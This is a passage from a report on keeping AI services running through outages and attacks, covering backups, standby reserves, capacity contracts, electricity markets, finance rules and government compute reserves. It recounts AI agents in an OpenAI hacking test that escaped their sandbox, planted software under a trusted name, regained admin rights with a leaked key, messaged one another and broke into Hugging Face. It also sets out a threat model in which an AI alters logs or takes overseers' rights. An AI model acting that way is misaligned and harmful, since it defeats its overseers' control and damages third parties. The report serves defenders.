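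The most detailed figures come from Sophos, which sells ransomware protection. In its 2024 survey, 94% of victims said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded, so attackers reached the backups of just over half of all victims. Those victims had a median recovery cost of $3 million, compared with $375,000 for the others, and 26% of them recovered within a week, compared with 46% of the others. Attackers who reached the backups had probably also got further into the rest of the network, so the loss of backups may explain only part of the difference in cost.

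An AI reserve is an easy target because it sits idle. If somebody deletes its weights or locks its emergency accounts, users won't notice until the main system fails. A firm that tests its reserve once a month could give an attacker up to a month to prepare to disable the main system.

Backup power needs the same protection. Simonovich and Beato note in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure* that software controls a data centre's generators and batteries. They advise operators to close unused network ports, monitor the equipment for intruders and periodically run the site on backup power. Simonovich works for Siemens Energy, which sells industrial security, but the advice is inexpensive to follow.

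The main defence for the stored copies is a time lock that stops even an administrator from deleting them for, say, 30 days. Thirty daily copies of a one-terabyte user database would cost $600 a month if storage costs $20 per terabyte a month. The lock also keeps data that customers have asked the firm to delete. India's technology ministry also advises keeping encryption keys and recovery codes apart from the backups, according to NDTV Profit's *PHP Vulnerability Explained*. A small automatic check, run every hour from outside the company's network, would reveal a disabled reserve much sooner than a monthly test. Staff should treat a failed check as a possible attack on the main system, even if that system is working normally.

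### Copying a compromise into the reserve

A standby that copies every change from the main system also copies an attacker's changes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. They got out through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages so that machines without internet access can install them. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents also planted their own software image in Artifactory under a trusted image's name. A machine that requested the trusted image could have received and run the planted one, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A standby that installs its software from the same store as the main system faces the same risk.

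Digital signatures guard against swapped files, including model weights. Software computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An authorised person signs the hash with a private key kept on an offline device. Before loading the weights, the standby computes the hash again and uses the matching public key to check the signature. A swapped file fails this check even if it has the same name as the original.

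Checking the signature on a one-terabyte model requires hashing the whole model, which adds about eight minutes to a cold start at 2 gigabytes per second, or half a minute if 16 machines each hash a part. The signature can't show whether someone tampered with the model before it was signed, and it gives no protection once an attacker has the private key.

User data changes all the time, so the firm needs copies from before the break-in. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, and responders discovered it on 5 July. A firm that kept only seven daily copies would have had no clean copy by then. With thirty, it could go back to 25 June but would lose ten days of changes. Weights are easier to protect because they stay the same until the firm changes models, so an offline copy made months ago is as good as a new one.

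### Readiness against isolation

The connections that let a hot standby take over quickly also give an attacker a way into it. An isolated cold standby is safer, but it takes longer to start and holds older data.

| Reserve | Link to the main system | Time to take over | Age of its data | If an attacker controls the main system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, with shared logins | Constant | Seconds | Seconds | Probably lost as well |
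| Warm, with separate logins | Opens once an hour to collect data | Minutes | Up to an hour | May have copied the compromise |
| Cold and offline | None between weekly copies | Hours | Up to a week | Safe if the last copy predates the break-in |

In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped all but one of the shipping company Maersk's roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that manage staff logins. The controllers all copied from one another, which protected Maersk well against the failure of any one machine but not against this attack. The one left intact was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to take it offline.

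Suppose a firm has six accidental outages a year of three hours each, plus the attack from the earlier sizing example, which stops the main system and everything connected to it for ten days once every five years. A connected hot standby takes over in a minute, and an isolated cold one in ten hours. With only the hot standby, the firm loses about 48 hours a year on average, nearly all of them to attacks. With only the cold one, it loses 20, mostly to accidental outages that end before the standby is ready. With both, it loses about two. The inputs are invented, but neither standby can replace the other as long as accidents are frequent and attacks are long.

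Keeping both doesn't have to double the cost, because the offline reserve can be small. It needs enough machines for the essential services, a signed copy of the weights and a weekly copy of the data. The larger expense is staff time, since somebody has to connect the storage, copy the data, disconnect the storage and check that the copy is complete. If a firm skips this for three months, its reserve will still be safe, but the data will be three months old.

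### Rebuilding in a clean environment

After an intrusion, repairing the affected machines is risky because the intruder may have left another way in. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage. They used it to make themselves administrators again, without a hidden program on the machines. OpenAI's responders then deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages, and began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company also rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the affected passwords and keys.

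A clean rebuild starts on machines the intruder has never reached. Staff create new accounts and keys, install software from the original suppliers, and check the signature on the model weights before restoring users' data. They should leave out any programs or scripts stored with the data, and connect the cluster to other systems last.

Rebuilding a reserve after an attack takes equipment as well as time. After ransomware hit the British Library in October 2023, the library still had safe copies of its digital collections but, according to its own review, lacked working infrastructure to restore them to. Investigators may also need the old machines as evidence. If two engineers can together rebuild and check four servers an hour, a reserve of forty takes them ten hours, which is too long for a service with a four-hour impact tolerance. The firm running that service would have to build the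 replacement servers in advance and keep them disconnected.

Responders need working AI tools of their own. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder with models from commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company.

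Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident. Renting eight GPUs, the number Ant Group used for GLM-5.2, would cost about $6,000 for a week at $4.50 an hour each. The firm should be able to start the model without relying on the systems under investigation. It should also practise using the model on an old log, because a general-purpose fallback model may be poor at forensic work.

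### Entering through an unpatched standby

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, showed how quickly attackers can exploit an unpatched machine. Either flaw could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports that a working attack tool leaked on 20 October, that attacks began within hours, and that the PHP team released its fixes on 21 October, a day earlier than planned.

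On the day the fixes were released, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to take websites offline if they couldn't patch them immediately, according to Khaleej Times' *US spy agency urges worldwide website updates after cybersecurity flaws exposed* (2026). ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* quotes similar advice from the British and European Union cybersecurity agencies. CISA had not yet seen attacks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*, but Cloudflare and several security firms had.

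The advice suggests a good test for any standby, whether or not it uses PHP. If a critical flaw became public in the morning, the standby should have the fix by that night. An idle server connected to the internet is as easy to attack as a busy one, and staff may have left it off their patching list. It may also run software too old for regular fixes. A scan found about 884,000 internet-facing machines with PHP 8.1 or older, which no longer gets routine security updates. CISA also advised taking such systems offline.

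A standby that is switched off already complies with the NSA's advice, but it isn't safe to connect until it has every fix it missed. Goldstein notes that Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026. In the earlier bank example, the fallback had three hours to start. If installing the missing fixes takes two and a half hours and starting the cluster takes another 45 minutes, the bank misses its target.

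If staff take the main system offline because of a security flaw, automatic failover may treat the shutdown as an outage and send users to a standby with the same flaw. Staff can prevent this by turning off automatic failover first. A better option is to patch the standby, move users to it and then patch the main system, with almost no interruption to the service. Organisations without that option had to choose between staying exposed and going offline. Wikipedia and several government websites went offline as a precaution, according to *NACSA Urges Local Organisations To Immediately Patch Internet-Facing PHP Systems*, from the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET.

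Patching the reserve immediately conflicts with the earlier advice to update it a week after the main system. Goldstein used to wait until others had tried a patch but believes companies no longer have time for that. The firm can apply critical security fixes to the standby within hours and delay new features and routine updates by a week. A faulty security fix can then break both the main system and the standby, so the firm should keep the offline reserve disconnected and unpatched until the fix has run elsewhere for some days.

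The standby needs repeated patching. Two days after the emergency fixes, the PHP project warned of another flaw, which it considered an unlikely risk. It planned to fix the flaw in the next routine release and recommended switching off one feature until then, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026). Staff who had patched the standby on 21 October and considered the job done would have missed this warning. If each round of patching takes three hours and there are 50 rounds a year, the standby adds 150 hours of work a year.

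### Provoking a switch to a weaker model

Automatic failover switches to a fallback model when the main model produces too many errors, so an attacker who can cause errors can influence which model runs. The fallback may be easier to manipulate because it is smaller or because the firm never gave it the same safeguards.

Safeguards around a model can matter as much as the model itself, so a firm that runs its usual model on a reserve cluster without the usual instructions and filters may be running a much less safe system. After the July intrusion, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised the surrounding infrastructure during a hacking test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's public products. This result comes from one unusual test, and the reduction may be much smaller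 elsewhere.

The fallback should therefore pass the same safety tests as the main model and use the same filters and monitoring. Monitoring a fallback that runs on 100 chips takes roughly 20 extra chips, by OpenAI's earlier estimate. If the firm doesn't plan for these chips, staff will have to choose during an emergency between turning users away and turning the monitor off.

The firm can also reduce what an attacker gains from a switch. After an automatic failover, it could restrict agents to reading and drafting until a person has investigated the cause, though this would delay some legitimate payments whenever the main model has an ordinary fault. The router could count the customers affected by errors rather than the failed requests, so that a single account can't trigger a switch for everyone, however many requests it sends. This works poorly for a service with few customers.

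### Driving up demand until the reserve is spent

A reserve large enough for accidents can run out when an attacker deliberately floods it with requests. AI services are vulnerable because one long request can take as much computing as hundreds of short ones. If the service rents more chips automatically, it may stay up but receive a large bill. An extra 160 H100s at $4.50 an hour each cost more than $17,000 a day.

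The demand may come from an organization's own agents. At OpenAI, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable on 4 July, a week before they broke into Hugging Face.

Per-customer limits are the main defence, and for AI they should count computing time as well as requests. Suppose 10,000 customers normally use 100 units of compute, and the firm has 25 to spare. If no customer may use more than five times the average, an attacker needs about 500 accounts to use up the spare units. A limit of twice the average raises that to 1,250 accounts, but also turns away honest customers on their busiest days. The firm could apply the looser limit normally and the tighter one only when less than half the spare capacity is left.

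The operator can also require a person to release part of the reserve, instead of letting automatic scaling use it. That part then takes perhaps 15 minutes to become available in a genuine surge, but a flood of malicious requests at night can't use up the whole reserve before anyone is awake.

### Attacks on the overseers

Attackers can also target the people who oversee an AI system and the tools they use. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as if it were a computer application, to find ways it could be attacked. The model covers the overseers, their supporting software, the AI system, its users, the overseers' managers, an outside advisory board, and the communications between them. Several of the researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

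The team applies STRIDE, an established checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | What it could mean for oversight | Main protections proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody logs in as an overseer with stolen credentials | Training against deception, encryption, intrusion detection |
| Tampering | Altered inputs or training data change how the AI behaves | Transparency about components, red teaming |
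| Repudiation | A bribed or threatened overseer, or the AI itself, hides forbidden actions by changing the logs | Red teaming, transparency, training against bribery and coercion |
| Information disclosure | An outsider reads monitoring data on its way to the overseers | Encryption |
| Denial of service | A flood of traffic cuts overseers off from their tools or from the AI | Network management, intrusion detection |
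| Elevation of privilege | The AI gains rights like the overseers' and overrides their commands | Red teaming, transparency |

Red teaming means having an independent group attack the system to find its weaknesses. Transparency here means keeping a record of the system's components and training data so that staff can spot a component that shouldn't be there.

Ditz and colleagues say overseers need to understand the AI, have the power to intervene, control their own actions and have the right intentions. They judge each threat by which of these conditions it undermines. A network attack removes the power to intervene, coercion removes overseers' control over their actions, and a bribe changes their intentions. In the paper's example, an attack on an eye clinic's network disables the doctors' oversight software, but the AI-assisted scanner can still work on its own. The arrangement therefore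 fails open, meaning that emergency examinations could continue without effective oversight.

The paper is a theoretical analysis without tests or attack statistics. It describes its protections as a minimum and leaves each organisation to rank the threats by likelihood and damage. It doesn't discuss standby overseers, who are in some ways harder to protect. Their accounts are powerful but rarely used, so a stolen one may go unnoticed for months. During an emergency, the regular staff may not recognise the voice of a stand-in who calls to ask for access.

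A firm can limit both risks by letting any overseer stop the AI alone, but requiring two people who know each other to restart it or widen its permissions. An impostor with one stolen account could still cause an outage, but could not restart an AI that somebody had stopped. Legitimate restarts would take longer.

OpenAI is building a similar safeguard for its own tests. If staff do not answer an urgent alert within a short time, software will end the test. This protects against an attacker who blocks the overseers' phones, but the same rule in a public service would let that attacker shut the service down.

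Alerts also help only if somebody is willing to act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI built the monitor and is judging it in hindsight.

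### When not to switch

Responders investigating the Artifactory outage on 5 July discovered that an apparent overload was actually an intrusion. They took the system offline and began sending traffic to a rebuilt copy about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They had fixed the vulnerability they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that agents were exchanging messages and building on one another's discoveries, and OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents used the rebuilt copy to reach the internet less than two days after it came online.

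If an attacker is still active and nobody knows how they got in, connecting the reserve may give them control of it as well as the main system. But most outages are accidents, and a firm that investigates every one before switching to the reserve loses much of the benefit of having a fast one.

Whether a firm should connect its reserve at once or wait to check for an attack depends on how much it could lose. Suppose downtime costs $50,000 an hour and the firm needs two hours to find out whether the cause is an attack. Waiting then costs $100,000. If the firm connects its only reserve during an attack and loses it, another ten days of downtime will cost $12 million, so waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of an attack is above about 0.8%. If the firm also has an isolated reserve that can start in ten hours, losing the hot standby costs only $500,000, and the firm should switch at once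 unless the chance of an attack is above 20%.

Some signs should push the estimate above either threshold, such as administrator accounts that nobody recognises, gaps in the logs, disabled alarms, or a reserve that failed its own checks shortly before the main system failed. Staff can check for these in a few minutes, before any switch to the hot standby. If they find one, they should stop automatic failover and handle essential work by hand while they look for how the attacker got in. The isolated reserve should stay disconnected until they have found the entry point and closed it on the reserve as well.

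## How companies pay for reserves

A firm can own spare machines and keep them idle, or pay a provider to keep capacity available. A firm that owns its machines doesn't depend on a provider, but it has to buy them for an emergency that may never come. Renting is usually cheaper, though some contracts that seem to guarantee capacity provide only a discount.

### What providers sell

Reserved Instances are one of three similarly named products sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. The customer commits to one type of machine for one or three years in return for a lower price, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*. The regional version is only a discount, and AWS does not set a machine aside. Tarre reports that Google Cloud also offers discounts for committed spending, which customers can use across machine types and locations.

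A Capacity Reservation holds machines in only one Availability Zone, a separate group of data centres within a region. The customer pays the full on-demand rate whether the machines run or not, according to AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*. A firm that reserves 20 machines and uses 15 pays for all 20. If the zone fails, the reservation fails too, so a firm that wants protection against losing a region must pay for a second reservation in another region.

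A Capacity Block holds GPUs between fixed dates, and AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* describes it as meant for short jobs. Customers can book a block of one day to several weeks, up to eight weeks ahead, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. They pay when they book. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed an H100 at $5.19 an hour in the United States and $4.72 in London and Tokyo, and the newer B200 at $12.36 in most regions. AWS planned to update the prices in October. A one-day test of a reserve with 16 H100s would have cost about $2,000 at the US price. Because emergencies are unpredictable, a firm would have to book one block after another to keep a reserve ready for them.

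Customers who rent a model can reserve throughput, the amount of work the model does for them each minute. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* measures it in dollars per minute at list prices. A customer who reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 pays 75 cents extra. A year's reservation at $2 a minute covers about $1.05 million of use, but a firm that needed it for 50 hours of emergencies would use only $6,000 of that. The customer can use the reserved amount in any region, which may help when only one region fails. But each reservation is for a specific model, so it would be worthless if a government suspended that model.

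For models released before GPT-5.6, OpenAI sells a similar product called Scale Tier, with a minimum term of 30 days. Very large customers can buy Guaranteed Capacity for one to three years. TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'* reports that these customers can request more than a billion tokens per minute, and that the programme is not aimed at smaller companies wanting to avoid an occasional outage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to keep enough capacity for the company's own products, according to Quartz (2026). In a severe shortage, OpenAI might be unable to supply both its Guaranteed Capacity customers and its own products.

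Fast mode, which OpenAI called Priority processing until July 2026, costs more per token but requires no advance purchase. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. If a customer's Fast mode traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may process the extra requests at the standard level. A failover causes such a rise, because a firm that normally sends OpenAI 2% of its requests would suddenly send 50 times as many.

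Anthropic no longer sells its equivalent, Priority Tier. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, existing commitments remain valid but don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Other customers get "best-effort availability".

| Product | What the customer pays | What the provider holds | Main gap in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Reserved Instance (regional) | A lower rate for one or three years | Nothing | There may be no free machine |
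| AWS Capacity Reservation | The full rate, used or not | Machines in one zone | The zone itself may fail |
| AWS Capacity Block | The whole price at booking | GPUs between fixed dates | The emergency may fall outside those dates |
| OpenAI Reserved Tier | A set amount per minute | Throughput for one model | The model may become unavailable |
| OpenAI Fast mode | A higher price per token | No fixed amount | A sudden rise in traffic may get standard service |
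| Anthropic Priority Tier | An existing commitment | Throughput for one older model version | New customers can't buy it |

### What a customer gets back after an outage

A service-level agreement (SLA) states how reliable a service should be and often what the provider owes if it falls short. OpenAI promises only its Enterprise customers 99.9% uptime in Fast mode. Anthropic's remaining Priority Tier commitments have a target of 99.5%.

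Over 90 days, 99.9% uptime allows about two hours of downtime, and 99.5% allows about 11. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the Claude API had about 20 hours of disruption in the 90 days to late April 2026. That figure covers the whole API, so Priority Tier customers may have had fewer errors.

Many customers have no uptime promise. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* says that the standard enterprise agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic don't include a published one. According to Redress Compliance, Microsoft promises 99.9% monthly uptime for OpenAI models on Azure, but the credits are small and most claims fail because customers haven't collected data that prove the breach. The promise covers only whether the service responds, so silent degradation would not count as a breach. Redress Compliance sells advice on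 such contracts, so it has an interest in making the standard terms look weak.

Even a generous credit would cover little of the loss from an outage. Suppose a firm spends $20,000 a month on a model, and its contract refunds a quarter of that month's bill after a serious outage. If a six-hour outage costs the firm $50,000 an hour, it loses $300,000 and gets back $5,000. OpenAI's Fast mode page gives the 99.9% figure but doesn't state what a customer receives if the company misses it, so a buyer should settle that before signing.

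### A fee for holding and a price for using

A two-part contract charges a small fee for holding capacity and a separate price for using it. Suppose a provider charges $1 an hour to hold a GPU and $4 an hour to use it, and the firm loses $500 for every hour that it needs a GPU and doesn't have one. When it needs the GPU, the contract saves it $500 − $4, or $496. If q is the share of hours in which it needs the GPU, the contract is worth buying when:

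q × $496 > $1

The firm should therefore sign if it expects to need the GPU more than about 0.2% of the time, or 18 hours a year. This is the newsvendor rule from the sizing section, with the usage price subtracted from the loss. If the reserve works in only half of the emergencies, the threshold doubles to 0.4%. For a firm that would lose only $20 an hour, the threshold is 6%.

A reservation at the full rate of $4 an hour has a threshold of 0.8%, or 70 hours a year. For 100 GPUs that the firm needs 1% of the time, the two-part contract costs about $911,000 a year, while the full-rate reservation costs $3.5 million. The full-rate reservation is cheaper only if the firm uses the GPUs more than 75% of the time.

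The provider can afford to charge $1 an hour only if it also earns money from the GPU while the firm isn't using it. If regular customers would pay $4 an hour and preemptible jobs bring in $3.20, the provider earns $4.20 an hour while it holds the GPU in reserve and $5 when the firm uses it. Without the preemptible jobs, it would earn only $1 an hour while holding the GPU and would do better to rent it to a regular customer.

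The provider may also have a reason to break its promise during a shortage. If the agreed usage price is $4 an hour and another customer offers $12, the provider gains $8 an hour by leaving the reserve customer without a GPU. The contract therefore needs a penalty of more than $8 per missing GPU-hour, and a higher one if bids could rise further. A $20 penalty would be enough to deter the provider in this case, but it would leave the customer with almost all of its $500 loss. The customer also needs a way to check that the provider has not sold the same spare GPU to several firms.

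AWS customers pay the full rate for Capacity Reservations from the start, and customers of OpenAI's Reserved Tier buy their usage in advance, so neither is a two-part contract. A large customer could try to negotiate one.

### Why companies may hold too little

A provider that keeps spare capacity has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. If it runs five sites where four would normally be enough, it pays for 25% more machines. Customers can't see the difference until something fails, so many will choose the cheaper rival. When the rival has an outage, some of its customers will switch to the provider with spare capacity, which neither they nor the rival helped pay for.

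Outages also cost customers much more than they cost the provider. Suppose each missing GPU-hour costs the provider $20 in lost sales and credits and costs its customers $500. If a spare GPU rents for $4.50 an hour, the provider would hold it only if customers needed it more than 22.5% of the time, but it would be worth holding for the customers if they needed it more than 0.9% of the time. The fifth site in the sizing example was needed in 3.5% of hours, so the provider would not build it unless customers paid extra.

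A third argument is that idle chips quickly lose value as better ones arrive. This is plausible over several years, since AWS charged $1.48 an hour for the older A100 in August 2026, less than a third of its price for an H100. But prices have risen recently. An H100 in Ohio cost $3.93 an hour in March 2025, according to an example on AWS's pricing page, and 32% more by August 2026. ITPro reports that AWS raised the price of a server with eight H200 chips from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in January 2026. By August it was $47.76.

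A company that held spare H100s over that period therefore lost more in forgone rent than in the chips' declining value. That lost rent is still a good reason to hold fewer spares, especially in a shortage, when idle chips could earn the most.

Preemptible work weakens this argument. If it covers $4.00 of the $4.50 rent, as in the sizing example, the threshold falls from 22.5% to 2.5%, and the provider would build the fifth site without extra payment. Smaller firms can do something similar internally. *Optimize unused capacity with Amazon EC2 interruptible capacity reservations*, an AWS post copied on thenote.app, describes a feature for using idle reserved machines.

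So the case that companies hold too little in reserve is weakest for large operators with plenty of work they can stop. It is stronger for isolated reserves, which would lose their isolation if they accepted outside jobs, and for backup oversight, because trained people have to stop their other work to practise. These reserves also matter most in an attack. But this argument rests on incentives. To show that companies really hold too little, someone would have to compare their reserves with their outage losses, and providers publish neither figure.

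### How electricity markets pay plants to be available

Some electricity markets deal with this problem by making everyone pay for spare capacity. The grid operator or the government decides how much capacity the system will need in a future year, and plant owners bid to supply it. As the trade association Energy UK (2026) explains, every winning bidder receives the price set by the last unit needed to reach the target. The plants also earn money from selling electricity, so the capacity payment works like the holding fee in a two-part contract.

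In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced a capacity price of $325 per megawatt per day for the year starting June 2028, the highest its rules allowed. That is about $119,000 per megawatt a year. The auction still left the grid 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard, which allows one shortage event in ten years. PJM has a 14.7% reserve margin for that year and says it may still meet demand, but with a greater risk of a shortage.

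In Britain, the government set a target of 39.4 gigawatts for its auction for 2029/30. According to *Final auction parameters, T-1 and T-4 Capacity Market auctions* (2026), it was willing to buy 37.9 gigawatts at the maximum price of £75 per kilowatt per year, and up to 40.9 gigawatts as the price fell to zero. NESO (2026), the system operator that runs the auctions, reports that the auction bought 40.1 gigawatts at £27.10, compared with £60 to £65 in the previous three auctions. A separate auction for 2026/27 ended at £5.

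Plants that fail to deliver pay a penalty. Flamm (2026), in *2026/27 RPM Delivery Year Settlement Updates*, gives PJM's formula. Per hour, it comes to:

penalty per missing megawatt = N × 365 ÷ 30

N is the daily amount per megawatt that a new plant would need from the capacity market on top of its other income. If N were $325, the same as the auction price, the penalty would be about $3,950 per megawatt for each hour, and a plant absent for 30 hours of emergency would lose a full year's capacity payment.

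Britain also penalises owners who lose their capacity agreement, for instance because they never build the plant. In July 2026 the government raised the highest termination fee from £35,000 to £45,500 per megawatt, according to CMS's *Capacity Market reset* (2026), a law firm's summary. The new fee is 1.7 times a year's payment at £27.10 per kilowatt. The owner may have to put up the same amount as collateral, so a company that goes bankrupt can't simply escape the fee.

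Customers pay the cost through their bills. Utility Dive quotes an estimate from Peter Cavan of Unison Energy that an industrial customer using ten megawatts will pay about $70,000 a month for capacity in 2028, up from around $6,000 in 2024.

PJM pays a power plant for the output it is expected to deliver when the grid is under most strain, rather than for its full capacity. AI buyers could do the same with standby compute. If a cluster of 100 GPUs fails one test in ten, a firm could pay the provider for 90 GPUs.

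A full capacity market would suit AI much less well. A megawatt from one plant can replace a megawatt from another, but a spare GPU may lack the right model, software, keys or network connection. Britain buys most of its capacity about four years ahead, and a particular AI chip may be out of date by then. Holding a GPU in reserve also costs much more than holding the generating capacity to run it. If an H100 and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, PJM's capacity price comes to two cents an hour, compared with $4.50 an hour to rent the GPU.

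There is also less need to force customers to pay for reserves in AI than in electricity. During a shortage, an AI provider can easily serve only the customers who bought a reserve, whereas a grid operator usually can't cut off only those who refused to pay for spare plants. AI customers can therefore pay for the protection they want, provided the contract is enforceable and they can test the reserve.

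### What financial regulators require

Financial firms in Britain and the European Union are less free to go without a fallback. The British rules on impact tolerances also require a firm to map the resources behind each important business service. If one of them is a rented AI model, the firm must plan for losing it and show that the service would stay within its tolerance. Shelby notes that this duty has been fully in force since 2025 and that the Financial Conduct Authority applies it to AI as it does to any other technology.

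The rules require a result, but firms can choose how to achieve it. A bank that can screen payments for a day with fixed rules and staff may not need a second model. Otherwise, it needs another provider, a model of its own, or a rebuilt manual process, and without one of these it is breaking the rules even before an outage occurs.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more detailed. It treats AI that supports a financial service as information technology, so firms must test its resilience, report serious incidents and manage the risks from its supplier. For critical or important functions, firms must also have an exit strategy and consider, before signing a contract, whether they could easily replace the supplier. They can still choose a single model provider, but must be able to explain how they would leave it.

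Both systems also reach some suppliers directly. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten financial stability, and regulators published the rules for such companies in November 2024. Shelby says commentators expect major AI and cloud providers to be designated. Designation would put duties on the provider, but a bank that rents its model would still have to keep its own service running. In May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI that reinforced existing expectations about suppliers and recovery from attacks.

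Much remains voluntary even for banks. Neither set of rules specifies a number of spare GPUs or requires a hot standby, and Shelby's tolerance for wrong answers is a proposal. Firms may also miss the duties they have. Shelby observes that one team often reviews an AI model for fairness and accuracy while another handles resilience, and that the two rarely share a register. The model can then pass every review without anyone asking what happens when it stops. These rules don't cover firms outside finance, though other laws may.

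Insurance can cover some of the remaining losses, although there is little public evidence about how policies treat AI outages. Policies for lost income commonly start paying only after a waiting period. If that period were eight hours, a customer would have received nothing for the Claude outage of 2 June 2026, which lasted less than six. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 lasted longer than that waiting period, but a policy might exclude losses caused by a government order. Before relying on insurance instead of a reserve, a firm should check the waiting period, any exclusions for government orders or generative AI, and whether the policy covers a supplier's failure.

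## Government reserves of compute and experts

Banking rules require each bank to prepare for its own failures, but in a pandemic or a war, a country may need more computing than any one organisation keeps spare. The United States has been trying since 2020 to arrange a shared reserve for such emergencies.

### The pandemic consortium and the 2021 blueprint

In March 2020, government agencies, universities and companies began lending computing time to researchers working on the coronavirus. Their COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium grew to 43 members with over 600 petaflops of computing power (600 million billion calculations a second), according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint for a permanent version of the consortium. The consortium reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects,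 including simulations of possible drugs.

The consortium had a working process within a week because it borrowed the National Science Foundation's system for reviewing proposals. But its members had signed no formal agreements, so it could support only open, publishable research, which excluded companies' confidential work on treatments. Other science projects that used the same machines also had to wait.

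The permanent reserve would draw on the same kinds of supplier. A programme office would recruit suppliers, propose when to activate the reserve and match researchers with machines, while a separate federal body would approve each activation. The council estimated costs of $2 million a year for the office, $2 million for software to link the machines, and an extra 20% on each participating agency's current computing spending.

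An agency that needs 100 units of compute would therefore buy 120 and use them all on normal days. In an emergency, it would have to hand over much more than the extra 20. If it gave up 60, its own staff would have 60 left, 40% less than they need. Like many company reserves, the arrangement relies on work that can be interrupted.

Researchers would apply with a proposal explaining the expected benefit and how they will publish the results. This process suits a pandemic that lasts for months, but a hospital whose AI service has just stopped could not wait for reviewers to read its proposal.

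Progress since 2021 has been slow. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, has a pilot office for the reserve, with members from the military, the Department of Energy and two research agencies. The office lists two activities, a report in December 2024 and a workshop in March 2025. The report (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a table-top exercise in which 20 experts talked through a gas leak in the Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in the Pacific Northwest. The council had wanted at least one exercise a year. IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) reports that the experts had yet to settle what the reserve was for, and that a lack of legal authority would hinder cooperation between agencies.

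### The wartime surge in military AI use

The 2026 proposals respond to Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day US air campaign against Iran. American forces struck 13,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan operations. Supporters of a reserve cite the sharp rise in Maven's use, but officials have given figures that seem to conflict. The figures below come from Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*, and *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026).

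| Figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 billion tokens a day | Use at its highest point | Breaking Defense |
| Up 4,425% | Peak daily use in tokens | Breaking Defense |
| 894 million tokens a day | "Agentic workflows" only | DefenseScoop |
| Up eightfold | Daily "AI data consumption" | Stanley |
| Up 89% and 38% | Classified and unclassified use, month to month | Breaking Defense |

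A rise of 4,425% to a peak of 20 billion tokens a day means the earlier peak must have been around 440 million. The 894 million covers only work by AI agents and may be an average, in which case it doesn't contradict a peak of 20 billion for all uses. An eightfold rise from 440 million would give 3.5 billion, which could be the total for an ordinary day during the war, but Stanley doesn't define the "data consumption" that rose eightfold. Checking whether these figures agree would require the daily totals.

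Even the highest figure, 20 billion tokens a day, is modest by commercial standards and doesn't by itself show that the country needs a huge reserve. It works out to about 231,000 tokens a second. If one GPU processes 1,000 tokens a second, an assumed speed that varies greatly between models, 231 GPUs could handle the average load, and about 1,200 could handle peaks of five times the average. At Fable 5's launch price for input, a day's tokens would cost $200,000. The count probably leaves out the models that search drone video, and it doesn't include retraining, which can take thousands of GPUs.

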